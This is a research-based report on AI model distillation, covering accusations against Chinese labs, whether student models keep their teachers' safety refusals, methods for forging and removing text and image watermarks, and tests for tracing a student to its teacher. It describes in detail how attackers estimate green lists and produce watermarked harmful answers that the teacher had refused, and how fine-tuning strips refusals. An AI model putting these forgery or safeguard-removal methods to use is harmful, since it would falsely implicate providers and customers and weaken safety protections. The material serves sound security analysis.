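Mistakes like these make the advisory a poor guide to which teacher contributed to which student. They don't show that the collection never happened, and the agencies may have intelligence they can't publish. The advisory also offers less independent confirmation than its authorship suggests, since some details, such as MiniMax's change of target within 24 hours, had already appeared in Anthropic's February post. The agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they present this as an inference and give no direct evidence of state direction.

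### How much the students gained

Evidence that a company collected answers does not show how much those answers improved its model. The agencies infer the benefit from the collection, arguing that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns show distillation to be the "critical core" of the companies' development work. But scale is a poor measure of benefit. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on 59,000 traces improved their student model hardly more than training on the best 1,000. A company may also collect far more than it uses.

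Anthropic goes further than the agencies on one point, naming Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as models that Alibaba trained on Claude's reasoning. It doesn't explain how it knows what happened to the answers after they left its servers. The labs may have revealed it themselves through their use of Claude. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure, so the code and the results may have passed through Anthropic's systems. Even this evidence would show only that a lab had trained a model on Claude's answers.

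A developer could measure the gain only by training the same student model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and none has published such a comparison. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected, but its report neither gives figures nor describes the experiments. The experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues make a substantial gain in reasoning plausible.

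People with access to non-public information disagree as well. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have come closer to American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with improvements in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure the role of distillation in China's AI industry as a whole.

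The agencies call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report had already said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of what V3 cost to develop, whether or not DeepSeek used distillation, and the agencies offer no estimate of their own.

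### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic's main argument that distillation is dangerous, and not just unfair, is that the student does not learn the safeguards that prevent Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In February it wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely" to keep these safeguards, and by September it said flatly that they do not transfer. It also said its own research showed that a student could become more capable in dangerous areas of biology and hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. That would be possible if general reasoning ability carries over from one subject to another, but Anthropic has not published the research. In April, Axios reported, the White House raised a different concern, that distillation can strip out protections meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

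A student model does not inherit safeguards that run outside the model it copies. Anthropic, for example, relies partly on classifiers, separate programs that examine requests to Claude and its answers and block the dangerous ones. The developer of a student trained on Claude's answers would have to build its own. Anthropic's classifiers can still affect what the student learns, because a blocked request yields no answer to train on.

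Claude's own tendency to refuse is different, because refusals are text that a student model can imitate. The copies of ChatGPT that Gudibande and colleagues trained learned to decline some requests, so some safeguards can transfer. But their training data came from general conversations, which included refusals. An imitator who asks only about coding will collect few refusals, and may delete those as failed answers when cleaning the data.

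A student may even lose safeguards that it had before. Researchers led by Xiangyu Qi showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless instructions, including the Alpaca collection, made it more willing to answer harmful requests. They removed refusals on purpose in other experiments, but they did not choose the harmless instructions for that effect. The result supports Anthropic's February wording better than its September wording, and it applies to permitted distillation and ordinary fine-tuning as much as to imitation attacks. In all these cases, the student's developer can test the finished model and train it to refuse again. The accusations against the Chinese labs do not include measurements of how often the named students refuse dangerous requests, or how often they refused them before training on Claude's answers.

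## Forging a model's watermark or fingerprint

A student model can learn its teacher's watermark the same way it learns to refuse, because both are patterns in its training text. This makes watermarks less reliable for identifying which model wrote a text. Someone who can reproduce a company's watermark can publish dangerous instructions that the company's own detector attributes to its model. Some watermarks also encode which customer received an answer, so a forger could frame that customer.

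### The green list

Most research on forging text watermarks concerns the design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023). Before the model picks each token, a program seeds a random number generator with the preceding token and a secret key, then uses it to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, and the model then samples as usual. The split changes from token to token and looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it.

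Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its probability by *e*^δ, and the program then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. With δ = 2, the factor is 7.4. Green tokens with a combined probability of 25% rise to 71%, but a red token with a probability of 99% only falls to 93%. The watermark therefore appears mainly where several words would fit, and it is weak in predictable text such as computer code.

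The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It counts the green tokens, *G*, among the *T* tokens of the text and compares the count with what γ predicts:

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

A writer who knows nothing about the lists uses green tokens about γ of the time, which gives a *z* near zero. A *z* above 4 occurs by chance in about 3 texts in 100,000. In one example with γ = 0.25, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, where 9 were expected by chance, giving a *z* above 7. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector detected 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages.

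### Estimating the lists from answers

The detector relies on a measurable bias in the teacher's text, and every customer receives text with the same bias. Suppose a word normally follows "the" 2% of the time. With δ = 2 and a combined green probability of 25%, it will follow "the" 5.7% of the time if it is green and 0.8% if it is red. In 1,000 uses of "the", that is about 57 times or 8 times, a gap much larger than the sampling error. An attacker who collects enough answers can reconstruct the green and red lists this way without learning the key. They also need to know how often the word would appear without the watermark, which another language model can estimate.

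Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated this approach. Their main target was a version of the scheme that its designers had recommended as hard to forge, in which the split depends on the three preceding tokens and the candidate token. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion three-token contexts, far too many to observe. But only one of the four tokens selects the random split each time, a choice made to help the watermark survive editing, so statistics about single preceding tokens are still informative. Without those statistics, the attack's success rate fell from around 80% to below 50%.

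They collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. A different, openly available model then wrote new texts while favouring the tokens that were probably green. On average, more than 80% of these texts were both rated acceptable in quality by GPT-4 and passed as watermarked by a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary text in 1,000. Success levelled off at about 10,000 queries, or $14. Another version of the watermark, in which all three preceding tokens jointly determine the split, was harder to forge, with success rates between 54% and 77%.

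The attacker can forge text that the teacher would refuse to write. One teacher, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, refused every harmful question in a test set, but 87% of the forged answers to those questions were good enough and carried its watermark. The attacker had estimated the lists from harmless news text. The same estimates also help to remove a watermark, since a paraphrasing program can use them to avoid green tokens. Doing so raised the program's success rate at removal on long texts from almost zero to over 80%.

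Newer attacks need less data or access. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) uses 10,000 watermarked texts, and *RLSpoofer* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning attack that worked against six watermarking schemes without access to the detector. In most of this research, including that of Jovanović and colleagues, the experimenters added the watermark to an open model themselves, so the success rates may not carry over to a commercial service. The watermark design is at least relevant to such services, since *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes green-list watermarks as the only kind then in use in prominent consumer language models.

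### Students that write the watermark

An attacker can also fine-tune a student model on watermarked answers, without any statistical analysis. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with 640,000 samples of 256 tokens each. At the illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, collecting these samples would cost about $4,100, roughly a hundred times as much as the attack by Jovanović and colleagues. The resulting model produces the watermark by itself, with ordinary sampling and no list of green tokens.

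The student learned the watermark less well when the green list changed more often. The researchers measured the watermark's strength by a p-value, the probability that unmarked text would look at least as strongly marked. When the list never changed, the student's typical p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, close to the teacher's 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. When the list depended on the preceding token, the student's was 8 × 10⁻⁷ and the teacher's was 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. With two preceding tokens, the student's p-value was only 0.1, too weak to be useful on a single passage. But the learned watermarks kept getting stronger with more data and showed no sign of levelling off, so changing the list may only increase the amount of data the student needs.

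Gu and colleagues also tried to forge a watermark. Their teacher was a chat model from Meta that gave no harmful answers to a set of toxic questions. They collected its watermarked answers to other requests, removed the refusals, and trained Stanford's Alpaca on the rest. Alpaca then answered 71% of the toxic questions harmfully. These harmful answers had a median p-value of 0.002, which would look suspicious to a casual user of the detector but is well above 0.00003, the p-value that corresponds to the threshold of *z* = 4. A careful provider using that threshold would therefore have attributed fewer than half of these answers to its model.

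A student model can also acquire its teacher's watermark when no one intends a forgery. A developer who trains on watermarked text, with or without permission, may release a model that reproduces the watermark, so that text its users generate is attributed to the teacher. *DITTO* (2025) uses this effect as a deliberate attack and reports that the forger can strengthen the watermark without noticeably worsening the text.

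Because of these attacks, a positive detection does not prove that the teacher wrote the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test calculates how likely the count of green tokens would be if the writer had no knowledge of the lists. A high *z* is strong evidence that the writer had such knowledge, but the writer could be the teacher, a forger who has estimated the lists, or a student that has absorbed them through training. The rate of 3 false positives in 100,000 applies only to people and models that know nothing about the lists, so it does not limit how often a detector will attribute forged text to the teacher.

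A positive result therefore shows only that a text resembles the teacher's watermarked output, not that the teacher wrote it. Gu and colleagues conclude that nobody should use watermarks to blame a particular model, but that watermarks are still useful for detecting machine-written text in general, where it matters less which model wrote it.

### Changing the key

A provider can make the lists harder to learn by using several keys. Gu and colleagues tested this by watermarking half of the training samples with one key and half with another. The student's p-value rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.01 for one key and 0.03 for the other. Jovanović and colleagues' attack was less sensitive to multiple keys. Between 68% and 73% of the forgeries still succeeded when the teacher picked one of four keys at random for each answer.

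Gu's student had learned both watermarks at once, each weakly, and a detector can use this effect to spot forgeries. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes choosing a key at random for each answer. A genuine answer should match only one key, but text from a forger who trained on answers with different keys tends to match several, so the detector can reject it. In the paper's tests, this reduced successful forgeries from 75% and 67% with a single key to 26% or less. The defence assumes that the forger cannot sort the answers by key, because a forger who could might train on one group and produce text that matches only that key.

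Using more keys also makes detection less reliable. A detector that tests 100 keys, each with a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, will wrongly flag about 3 ordinary texts in 1,000 unless it raises its threshold and misses more watermarked ones. Switching keys within an answer is worse. If γ is 0.25 and a token counts as green when it is on either of two lists, then 44% of the tokens in unmarked text are green, which makes a watermark hard to detect. Replacing the key every month would force a forger to start again, but that would cost only $14 to $42 each time, which is little deterrent. The provider would also have to keep testing old keys to recognise old answers.

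Making each list depend on more of the preceding tokens also helps, as the weak result with two tokens showed. But changing one word then alters the lists for more of the words that follow, so the watermark becomes easier to remove by accident or on purpose.

### Looking for what the forger did not know

Gloaguen and colleagues examine texts that have already passed the detector, without changing the watermark. A forger knows a token's colour only in combinations of words that appeared often enough in the collected answers, and has to guess in rare ones. Forged text should therefore have a higher share of green tokens in common combinations than in rare ones. Text from the real watermarking program should not show this difference, because the program has every list.

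The test measures the correlation *S* between whether a token is green and how common its combination is in a large body of text. In the simplest version, if the watermark is genuine, √*T* × *S* follows a standard normal distribution, where *T* is the number of tokens. The test flags the text when this value is more than 2.6 away from zero. A correlation of 0.05 gives 2.7 in a text of 3,000 tokens but only 1.1 in a text of 500, so short forgeries are hard to catch.

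Genuine text can also show some correlation, because the watermark has little effect on predictable words, and these often belong to common phrases. The researchers correct for this by having the teacher write its own continuation of the text's first 25 tokens and comparing the two correlations. This requires running the teacher for every suspect text.

With 3,000 tokens, the test caught at least 91% of forgeries in every setting, both from Jovanović's method and from students like Gu's, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. With 500 tokens, it caught between 16% and 62%. Jovanović's forgeries averaged about 450 tokens, so an investigator would typically need six or seven texts from the same source to reach 3,000. Gloaguen and colleagues offer no guarantee against forgers who know about the test, and they suspect that a forger could avoid it by choosing queries to learn the lists more evenly.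 Collecting more text should also leave fewer gaps in the forger's knowledge of the lists.

### Editing a genuine answer

An attacker can forge some text without knowing the lists by changing a few words in a genuine answer, for example by inserting "not" into medical advice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text in which every token is green and someone replaces 200 tokens as damagingly as possible. Each replacement can turn both the new token and the one after it red, which leaves 600 green tokens. With γ = 0.5, *z* is still 6.3. They meant this as evidence that the watermark is hard to remove, but it also means that a forger can make many changes to the text's meaning while keeping the watermark detectable.

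The test for gaps in a forger's knowledge does not help here, because the teacher chose most of the tokens, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that genuine text still passes as genuine after people edit it. *DualGuard* (2025) proposes a two-watermark scheme meant to reveal malicious additions and trace their source. Any watermark that tolerates editing faces a similar difficulty, because a detector that accepts harmless corrections may also accept a small change that reverses the meaning.

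### Forged images

A diffusion image generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a prompt, until a picture remains. Some watermarks hide a pattern in the starting noise. Tree-Ring puts rings in the noise's frequencies, and Gaussian Shading, in its usual form, uses an encoded message to determine which numbers in the noise are positive. To check a picture, the detector runs the steps backwards to approximate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern.

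Running the steps backwards requires no key, and Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* that it doesn't require the model that generated the picture either. They recovered the noise from one watermarked picture with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public generator. An attacker can then generate a new picture from that noise, or alter an existing photograph until its recovered noise is similar to that of the watermarked picture.

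The table shows the percentage of altered pictures that the detector accepted. For comparison, the researchers tested an older attack that averages 5,000 watermarked pictures to extract a common pattern. The detector's false-positive rate was one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring.

| Model whose watermark they forged | Gaussian Shading, one picture | Gaussian Shading, 5,000 averaged | Tree-Ring, one picture | Tree-Ring, 5,000 averaged |
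|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, retrained on anime | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| PixArt-Σ | 96 | 0 | 84 | 93 |
| FLUX.1 | 95 | 0 | 23 | 90 |

Averaging requires a pattern that recurs from picture to picture. According to *SemBind* (2026), most watermarks in the starting noise now vary too much for it to work. The forger no longer needs a large collection, however, because they can copy the noise of a single picture without understanding it. Gaussian Shading can also identify the user who requested a picture. Among 100,000 possible users, the detector traced the forgeries to the person whose picture the attackers had copied as often as it accepted them.

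More rounds of alteration made the attack succeed more often but also distorted the photographs more. The damage to faces and lettering was bad enough that the researchers added a way to protect chosen areas. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that a forger without access to the target model cannot reduce the distortion below a certain level.

One defence is to tie the watermark to what the picture shows. SemBind does this, but *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that its detector still accepted up to 55% of altered photographs and 46% of newly generated forgeries when the forger used the owner's own model. The paper proposes Tripwire-WM, which leaves the watermark in the signs of the noise values and writes a coded summary of the picture into their sizes. A forger who copies the noise also copies the summary, which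 then does not match the new picture. Tripwire-WM's detector accepted none of the altered photographs and at most 1.8% of the newly generated forgeries, while accepting at least 99% of unprocessed genuine pictures.

The owner can also detect the forgery from the mismatch, whereas SemBind's detector classifies a failed forgery as it would any unmarked photograph. But the owner must generate every picture twice, first as a draft to summarise and then with the summary in its noise. The network that writes the summaries must stay secret, and the forger must not be able to query the detector. These results come from the designers' own tests.

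### Natural fingerprints

Image generators also leave unintended traces, such as regularities in the fine noise of their pictures. Investigators can train a classifier to recognise these traces without help from the generator's developer, but it can be fooled like other image classifiers. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can alter a photograph until the classifier names whichever generator the attacker wants to blame, much as Papernot and colleagues altered digits until their teacher misread them. *SPRINT* (2025) cites recent evidence that public fingerprint tests can be highly vulnerable to such forgery and to fingerprint removal, and proposes keeping part of the test secret. Secrecy makes forgery harder, but outsiders must then trust whoever runs the test.

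### Signatures

Green-list detection has the same drawback, because a platform or a court needs the key to check for a watermark, and anyone with the key can also write watermarked text. Digital signatures separate these two abilities by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. Seeing many signed messages doesn't help an attacker sign a new one, so an unlimited supply of samples from the teacher doesn't help a forger.

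In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), Fairoze and colleagues hide a signature in the model's choice of words. A student model trained on such text might imitate its style, but it could not produce a valid signature for a new text. The scheme needs long answers because the choice of words has to carry the whole signature. If each token has an entropy of 0.3 nats (0.43 bits), as in the earlier illustration, a 512-bit signature needs at least about 1,200 tokens. The signature is also easy to remove, so the scheme is better for providers who want to prove that a text is theirs than for those who want to catch people hiding their use of a model.

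*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) sets out formal requirements for watermarks that survive editing and still resist forgery. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), researchers have shown that publicly checkable watermarks can have both properties, but current embedding methods are not robust enough to make them practical. Even a perfect version would have to accept texts that differ slightly from the original, so a forger could still make small edits to a genuine answer and keep its watermark.

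A provider can instead store the signature next to the content, as signed metadata in the file. This takes no room in the text or picture, works for answers of any length, and can expose a change to a single character. A forger cannot make a valid signature without stealing the private key or getting the provider to sign the content. But the signature is lost when someone copies the text into another document or takes a screenshot of the picture, so a missing signature is not evidence that a person made the content.

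## Tracing a student back to its teacher

A developer who suspects that someone has copied its model can query the suspected copy as many times as it needs, just as an imitator queries a teacher. With enough answers, it can reveal even a faint trace of the teacher. A larger sample helps rule out chance, but not other explanations for the trace. For example, the suspected copy may have learned it from public web pages that contain the teacher's output.

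### The trace of a watermark

The best-understood traces come from green-list watermarks, which use a secret key to select the tokens the teacher will favour, called the green list. A student trained on marked text picks up part of this preference, an effect called radioactivity. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) develops a test for it. The test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the student's choice of tokens is independent of the key. Under that hypothesis, each token is green with probability γ, the green list's share of the vocabulary, and a sample of *N* independent tokens should contain about γ*N* green ones.

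Suppose γ is 0.25 and 26% of a student's tokens are green. A sample of 20,000 tokens then contains 5,200 green ones, where chance predicts 5,000:

*z* = (5,200 − 5,000) / √(20,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 200 / 61.2 = 3.3.

A model that was not trained on the teacher's output would score this high about 5 times in 10,000. If the share is still 26% among 200,000 tokens, *z* is 10.3, and the probability falls to about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. Reaching a given *z* with an excess of ε requires *z*²γ(1 − γ)/ε² tokens. For *z* = 4, that is 30,000 tokens for an excess of one percentage point and 3 million for a tenth of a point.

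The test is valid only if the tokens are independent, and a language model's tokens often are not. If a student repeats a phrase 100 times, a green token in it counts 100 times, so the test counts each combination of context and next token only once. Prompts also often contain marked text, and even a student that never trained on such text tends to copy from its prompt, so the test skips any context that the prompt already contains. When Sander and colleagues applied only the first rule to a student that had never trained on marked text, and queried it without access to its weights, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰, so the test would almost certainly have given a false positive. With both rules, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a student.

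Green lists for different contexts are unrelated, so a student favors green tokens only after contexts that appeared in its training data. The examiner therefore has to test those contexts. If the student's weights are public, the examiner can run the teacher's marked text through the student and record the token it predicts at each point. Otherwise, the examiner has to prompt the student for new text and count only the tokens that follow contexts common in the teacher's writing.

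Sander and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers, then trained first-generation Llama models on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples. The table shows how strong the evidence was and what share of the training text had to be watermarked.

| Text available to the examiner | With the student's weights | With queries only |
|---|---|---|
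| The marked answers used in training | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked |
| Other marked text from the teacher | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with at least 10% marked |

The second row is more realistic, because an imitator who spreads requests over many accounts makes it hard for the owner to know which answers became training data. The query-only test used about 1.5 million tokens from the student, which would cost about $38 at the illustrative price of $25 per million. Of those tokens, 600,000 remained after filtering.

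The watermark's design affects detection as much as the amount of data does. When all the training text was watermarked, the tester could only query the student, and 30,000 tokens were scored, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ if each green list depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ if it depended on two, and 0.04 if it depended on four. Using fewer preceding tokens makes copies easier to trace but also makes the watermark easier to forge.

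### Removing the trace

An imitator can weaken the trace by training further on other text. In one of Sander and colleagues' experiments, a second round of fine-tuning on human conversations raised the typical p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence.

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate removal of the watermarks a student inherits from its teacher. They trained two small Llama students on 200,000 questions and answers from a 9-billion-parameter teacher. Ordinary paraphrasing of the training text weakened the inherited watermarks but did not always hide them. Two methods that targeted the watermark raised the median p-value for detection above 0.01 in every setting, and they concluded that both methods had removed it completely.

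Their own figures cast some doubt on this for one of the methods. With a green list that depended on one preceding token, the median p-value after removal was 0.099 for 10,000 tokens, 0.034 for 20,000 and 0.012 for 30,000. This steady fall suggests that a faint trace remained. If the trend continued, 300,000 tokens would give a *z* of about 7, so an examiner who collected that much text might still trace the student to its teacher.

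The other method left no such trend but did much more damage. On a conversation test scored out of ten, the 7-billion-parameter student had improved from 2.64 to 3.99 by training on the teacher's answers. With this method it scored 2.94, losing more than three-quarters of the improvement. The student with the faint trace scored 4.02. These results come from one teacher and two small students, but they suggest that a capable imitator can at least make tracing much harder.

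Pan and colleagues also tested SynthID-Text, a watermark Google has built into its Gemini chatbots. When it depended on two preceding tokens, they could not detect it in the student, even with a million tokens and no attempt to remove it. A watermark can therefore identify a company's own text well and still be useless for tracing students.

### Marks designed for tracing

An ordinary green-list watermark raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including tokens so unlikely that they teach the student almost nothing. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, concentrate the change where a student will learn most from it. The owner can't know which student an imitator will use, so a small model of the owner's choosing, the proxy, stands in for it. At each step the proxy gives every token *t* a probability *q*ₜ, and the green tokens have a combined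 probability *L*. The owner then changes the teacher's score for each token in proportion to

Δₜ = *q*ₜ(1 − *L*) if *t* is green, and Δₜ = −*q*ₜ*L* if it is red.

If *L* is 0.5, for example, a green token with a probability of 40% gets 0.2 and one with 1% gets 0.005, while a red token with 30% gets −0.15. The formula approximates how much training on each token would raise the proxy's total probability of writing green tokens.

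To test a suspect model, the examiner measures its average probability *g* of continuing with a green token, over *n* contexts with different endings. If the suspect is unrelated to the key, the probability of an average at least this high is at most exp(−2*n*(*g* − γ)²). With γ = 0.5 and *g* = 0.51, this upper bound is 0.018 for 20,000 contexts and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for 200,000. The true probability is usually lower.

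Xu and colleagues compared their fingerprint with the ordinary watermark by training 100 students on text marked with each and another 100 on unmarked text. In the hardest setting, they could only query the student, it came from a different family than the proxy, and they did not test it on its training text. At thresholds that flagged none of the students trained on unmarked text, they detected 55% of those trained on fingerprinted text and 24% of those trained on text with the ordinary watermark.

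At that strength, the fingerprint lowered the teacher's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems to 67%, compared with about 80% at a lighter setting. Few paying customers would accept such a loss, and Xu and colleagues expect providers to fingerprint only their answers to suspicious requests. The student may then train on a mixture of fingerprinted and ordinary answers, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments the evidence weakened as the fingerprinted share fell.

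### Resemblance without a mark

None of this helps an owner who did not mark the teacher's answers before someone collected them. The examiner then has to rely on patterns that the student acquired by accident.

The simplest evidence of copying is that a model gives another model's name as its own. When DeepSeek's V3 came out, users reported that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Anyone can run this test with one question, but it has no known error rate. DeepSeek trained on web pages that included OpenAI answers, and some of those presumably named ChatGPT, so V3 could have learned the name without deliberate copying. An imitator can also delete the teacher's name from the training data, so a model that gives its own name may still be a copy.

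Writing style is harder to remove. In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues trained small GPT-2 students on summaries, answers and instructions from five open models, then tried to identify each student's teacher from the student's text. Measures of overall similarity were nearly useless, but patterns of grammar worked better. The researchers labelled each word by its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition ("the main cause of"). A classifier using these patterns identified the right teacher roughly 50% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

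The method needs only text from the student and from each candidate teacher. But it always picks one of the candidates, so it would assign a teacher even to a student that had none. Even with five candidates, it was wrong in at least 30% of cases.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For each candidate teacher, they measured how much the loss on that teacher's answers fell between the earlier version and the suspect. Suppose the loss fell from 0.6 to 0.5 on Llama's answers and from 0.9 to 0.6 on R1's. The suspect's loss is still lower on Llama's answers, but it fell three times as much on R1's, so R1 is the more likely teacher.

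This method picked the right teacher out of four for all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves and held out for the test. It also picked R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models known to have learned from R1. One student showed the signal after only 32 training examples. However, the examiner needs the token probabilities of both versions of the suspect model, which usually means having their weights. The method also needed R1's reasoning traces, and it failed for all seven public models when the researchers used only R1's final answers. An owner that hides its model's traces from customers could still run the test with its own copies.

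Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher proved much harder than picking the best match. Rawat and colleagues required the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by a margin, which they set using students with known teachers. They then removed the true teacher from the list. The test never named a wrong teacher if they had used the true teacher's other students to help set the margin, but it did so for 5 of the 19 students if the true teacher was completely new to the test. The test also failed to identify the teacher for six of the seven students of a Llama model that does not write long reasoning traces.

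These errors matter for the paper's most striking finding, that R1 was the closest match for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The researchers compared QwQ with an earlier preview version and called the result preliminary. R1's visible traces may have given it an advantage over candidates such as o1, whose traces they could not see. Any training that taught QwQ to reason longer might also have made R1's long traces easier for it to predict.

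Rawat and colleagues found a more specific clue in the unusual Unicode characters that OpenAI's o1 and o3 often use. They replaced these characters with plain codes and measured how much a suspect's loss rose, again relative to the earlier version. It rose by at least 0.057 for each of four students of o1, but also by 0.037 for one of Google's Gemma models, which the researchers had no reason to think had learned from o1. Chance can't plausibly explain the Gemma increase (p = 5 × 10⁻¹¹).

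### Shared weights

Some tests instead check whether the suspect started from another model's parameters. Nikolić and colleagues give the suspect and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. They also compare the suspect with control models that are not its ancestors. The possible parent passes the test only if it matches the suspect significantly more often than every control does, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

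The test needs only queries. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were truly derived, and it found 80% to 90% of all derived pairs. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, and their developers were not trying to hide the models' origins. The choice of controls also affects the errors. If the controls for a medical model are all general-purpose models, any other medical model may look like its parent.

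A high score does not show distillation. A student that began as Qwen and then trained on Claude's answers would probably still agree with Qwen most often, so the test would identify its starting point rather than its teacher. Knowing the starting point is still useful, because the examiner can use that model as the reference in a test like that of Rawat and colleagues.

### Recognising particular answers

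An owner who kept records of the teacher's answers can look for signs that the student was trained on them. A model usually assigns slightly more probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it wasn't. A single example is weak evidence, so dataset inference, which Maini, Yaghini and Papernot proposed in 2021, combines evidence from many examples.

The owner of a generative teacher can easily produce similar text for comparison. For each recorded question, the owner can have the same version of the teacher write a second answer and check which of the two the student assigns a higher probability. A student trained on neither should favor the recorded answer half the time. If the recorded answer scores higher in 52% of 10,000 pairs, the result is four standard errors above chance (*z* = 4). The same teacher wrote both answers, so a general resemblance to the teacher cannot explain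 the difference.

The owner needs the student's token probabilities and must know which answers the imitator probably used. When Sander and colleagues had both, tests of this general kind gave p-values as low as 10⁻³⁰, but the tests failed without the right answers. Xu and colleagues note that attempts to recognise individual texts from a language model's original training are usually about as accurate as guessing. An imitator who trains on each answer only once, or rewrites it first, will also leave less evidence for the test to detect.

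*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) reports that a student can reveal which examples its teacher trained on, because distillation passes the teacher's peculiarities to the student. A student might therefore seem to have memorized an answer that only an intermediate model trained on, so apparent recognition does not prove that the student trained directly on the original teacher's outputs.

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

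A student can also acquire a trait from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They train a student on the numbers alone and then ask it for its favourite animal, and some students name the cat.

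In the original experiments, a small GPT-4.1 model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured owls, it did so about 60% of the time. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student started from different models. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation. If the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student's starting model, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, also moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. This argument does not apply to models with unrelated parameters.

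This makes the effect a poor way to trace most commercial copying. It might show that a Qwen student had learned from another Qwen model, but Anthropic could not expect a hidden preference in Claude to appear in a Qwen student. The effect may also depend on how the student was trained. The title of the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Researchers have found subliminal learning in Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI models, but outsiders cannot test the LoRA explanation on OpenAI's models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

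For an examiner, the main lesson of the experiments is that odd habits shared by related models are not evidence of a common outside teacher. Two models from the same family can share such habits because they started from the same parameters, and one can then pass further habits to the other through data that looks harmless.

### Innocent explanations and hidden teachers

Public text can contaminate every test described so far. People post model answers on websites, in code repositories and in published datasets, and a developer who collects web pages will pick up some of them. If the answers carry a watermark, the radioactivity test may correctly find that the student trained on marked text, even if its developer never queried the teacher. Someone who can forge the watermark could also put marked text where a rival is likely to collect it.

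The evidence is weaker and harder to interpret when a student has several teachers. Pan and colleagues trained one student on equal amounts of text from two watermarked teachers whose green lists were opposites. With either teacher alone, the p-value was 4 × 10⁻²⁸, but with both it was 0.28 for one key and 0.72 for the other. Opposite lists are an extreme case, but mixing text from more teachers with random keys also made each watermark harder to detect, while the student performed about as well. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for models derived from several others, which returns a set of likely sources with a chosen level of confidence that it includes all the true ones.

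A middle model can hide the teacher altogether. The first teacher may still influence the student if the middle model learned from that teacher, although *TraceForge* (2026) claims that the provenance question goes away when a model whose terms permit distillation writes the training data. If an excess of green tokens shrinks from one percentage point in the middle model to a tenth of a point in the final student, the examiner needs 100 times as many tokens to detect it in the student. A developer can also be incriminated without having known where the middle model's habits came from.

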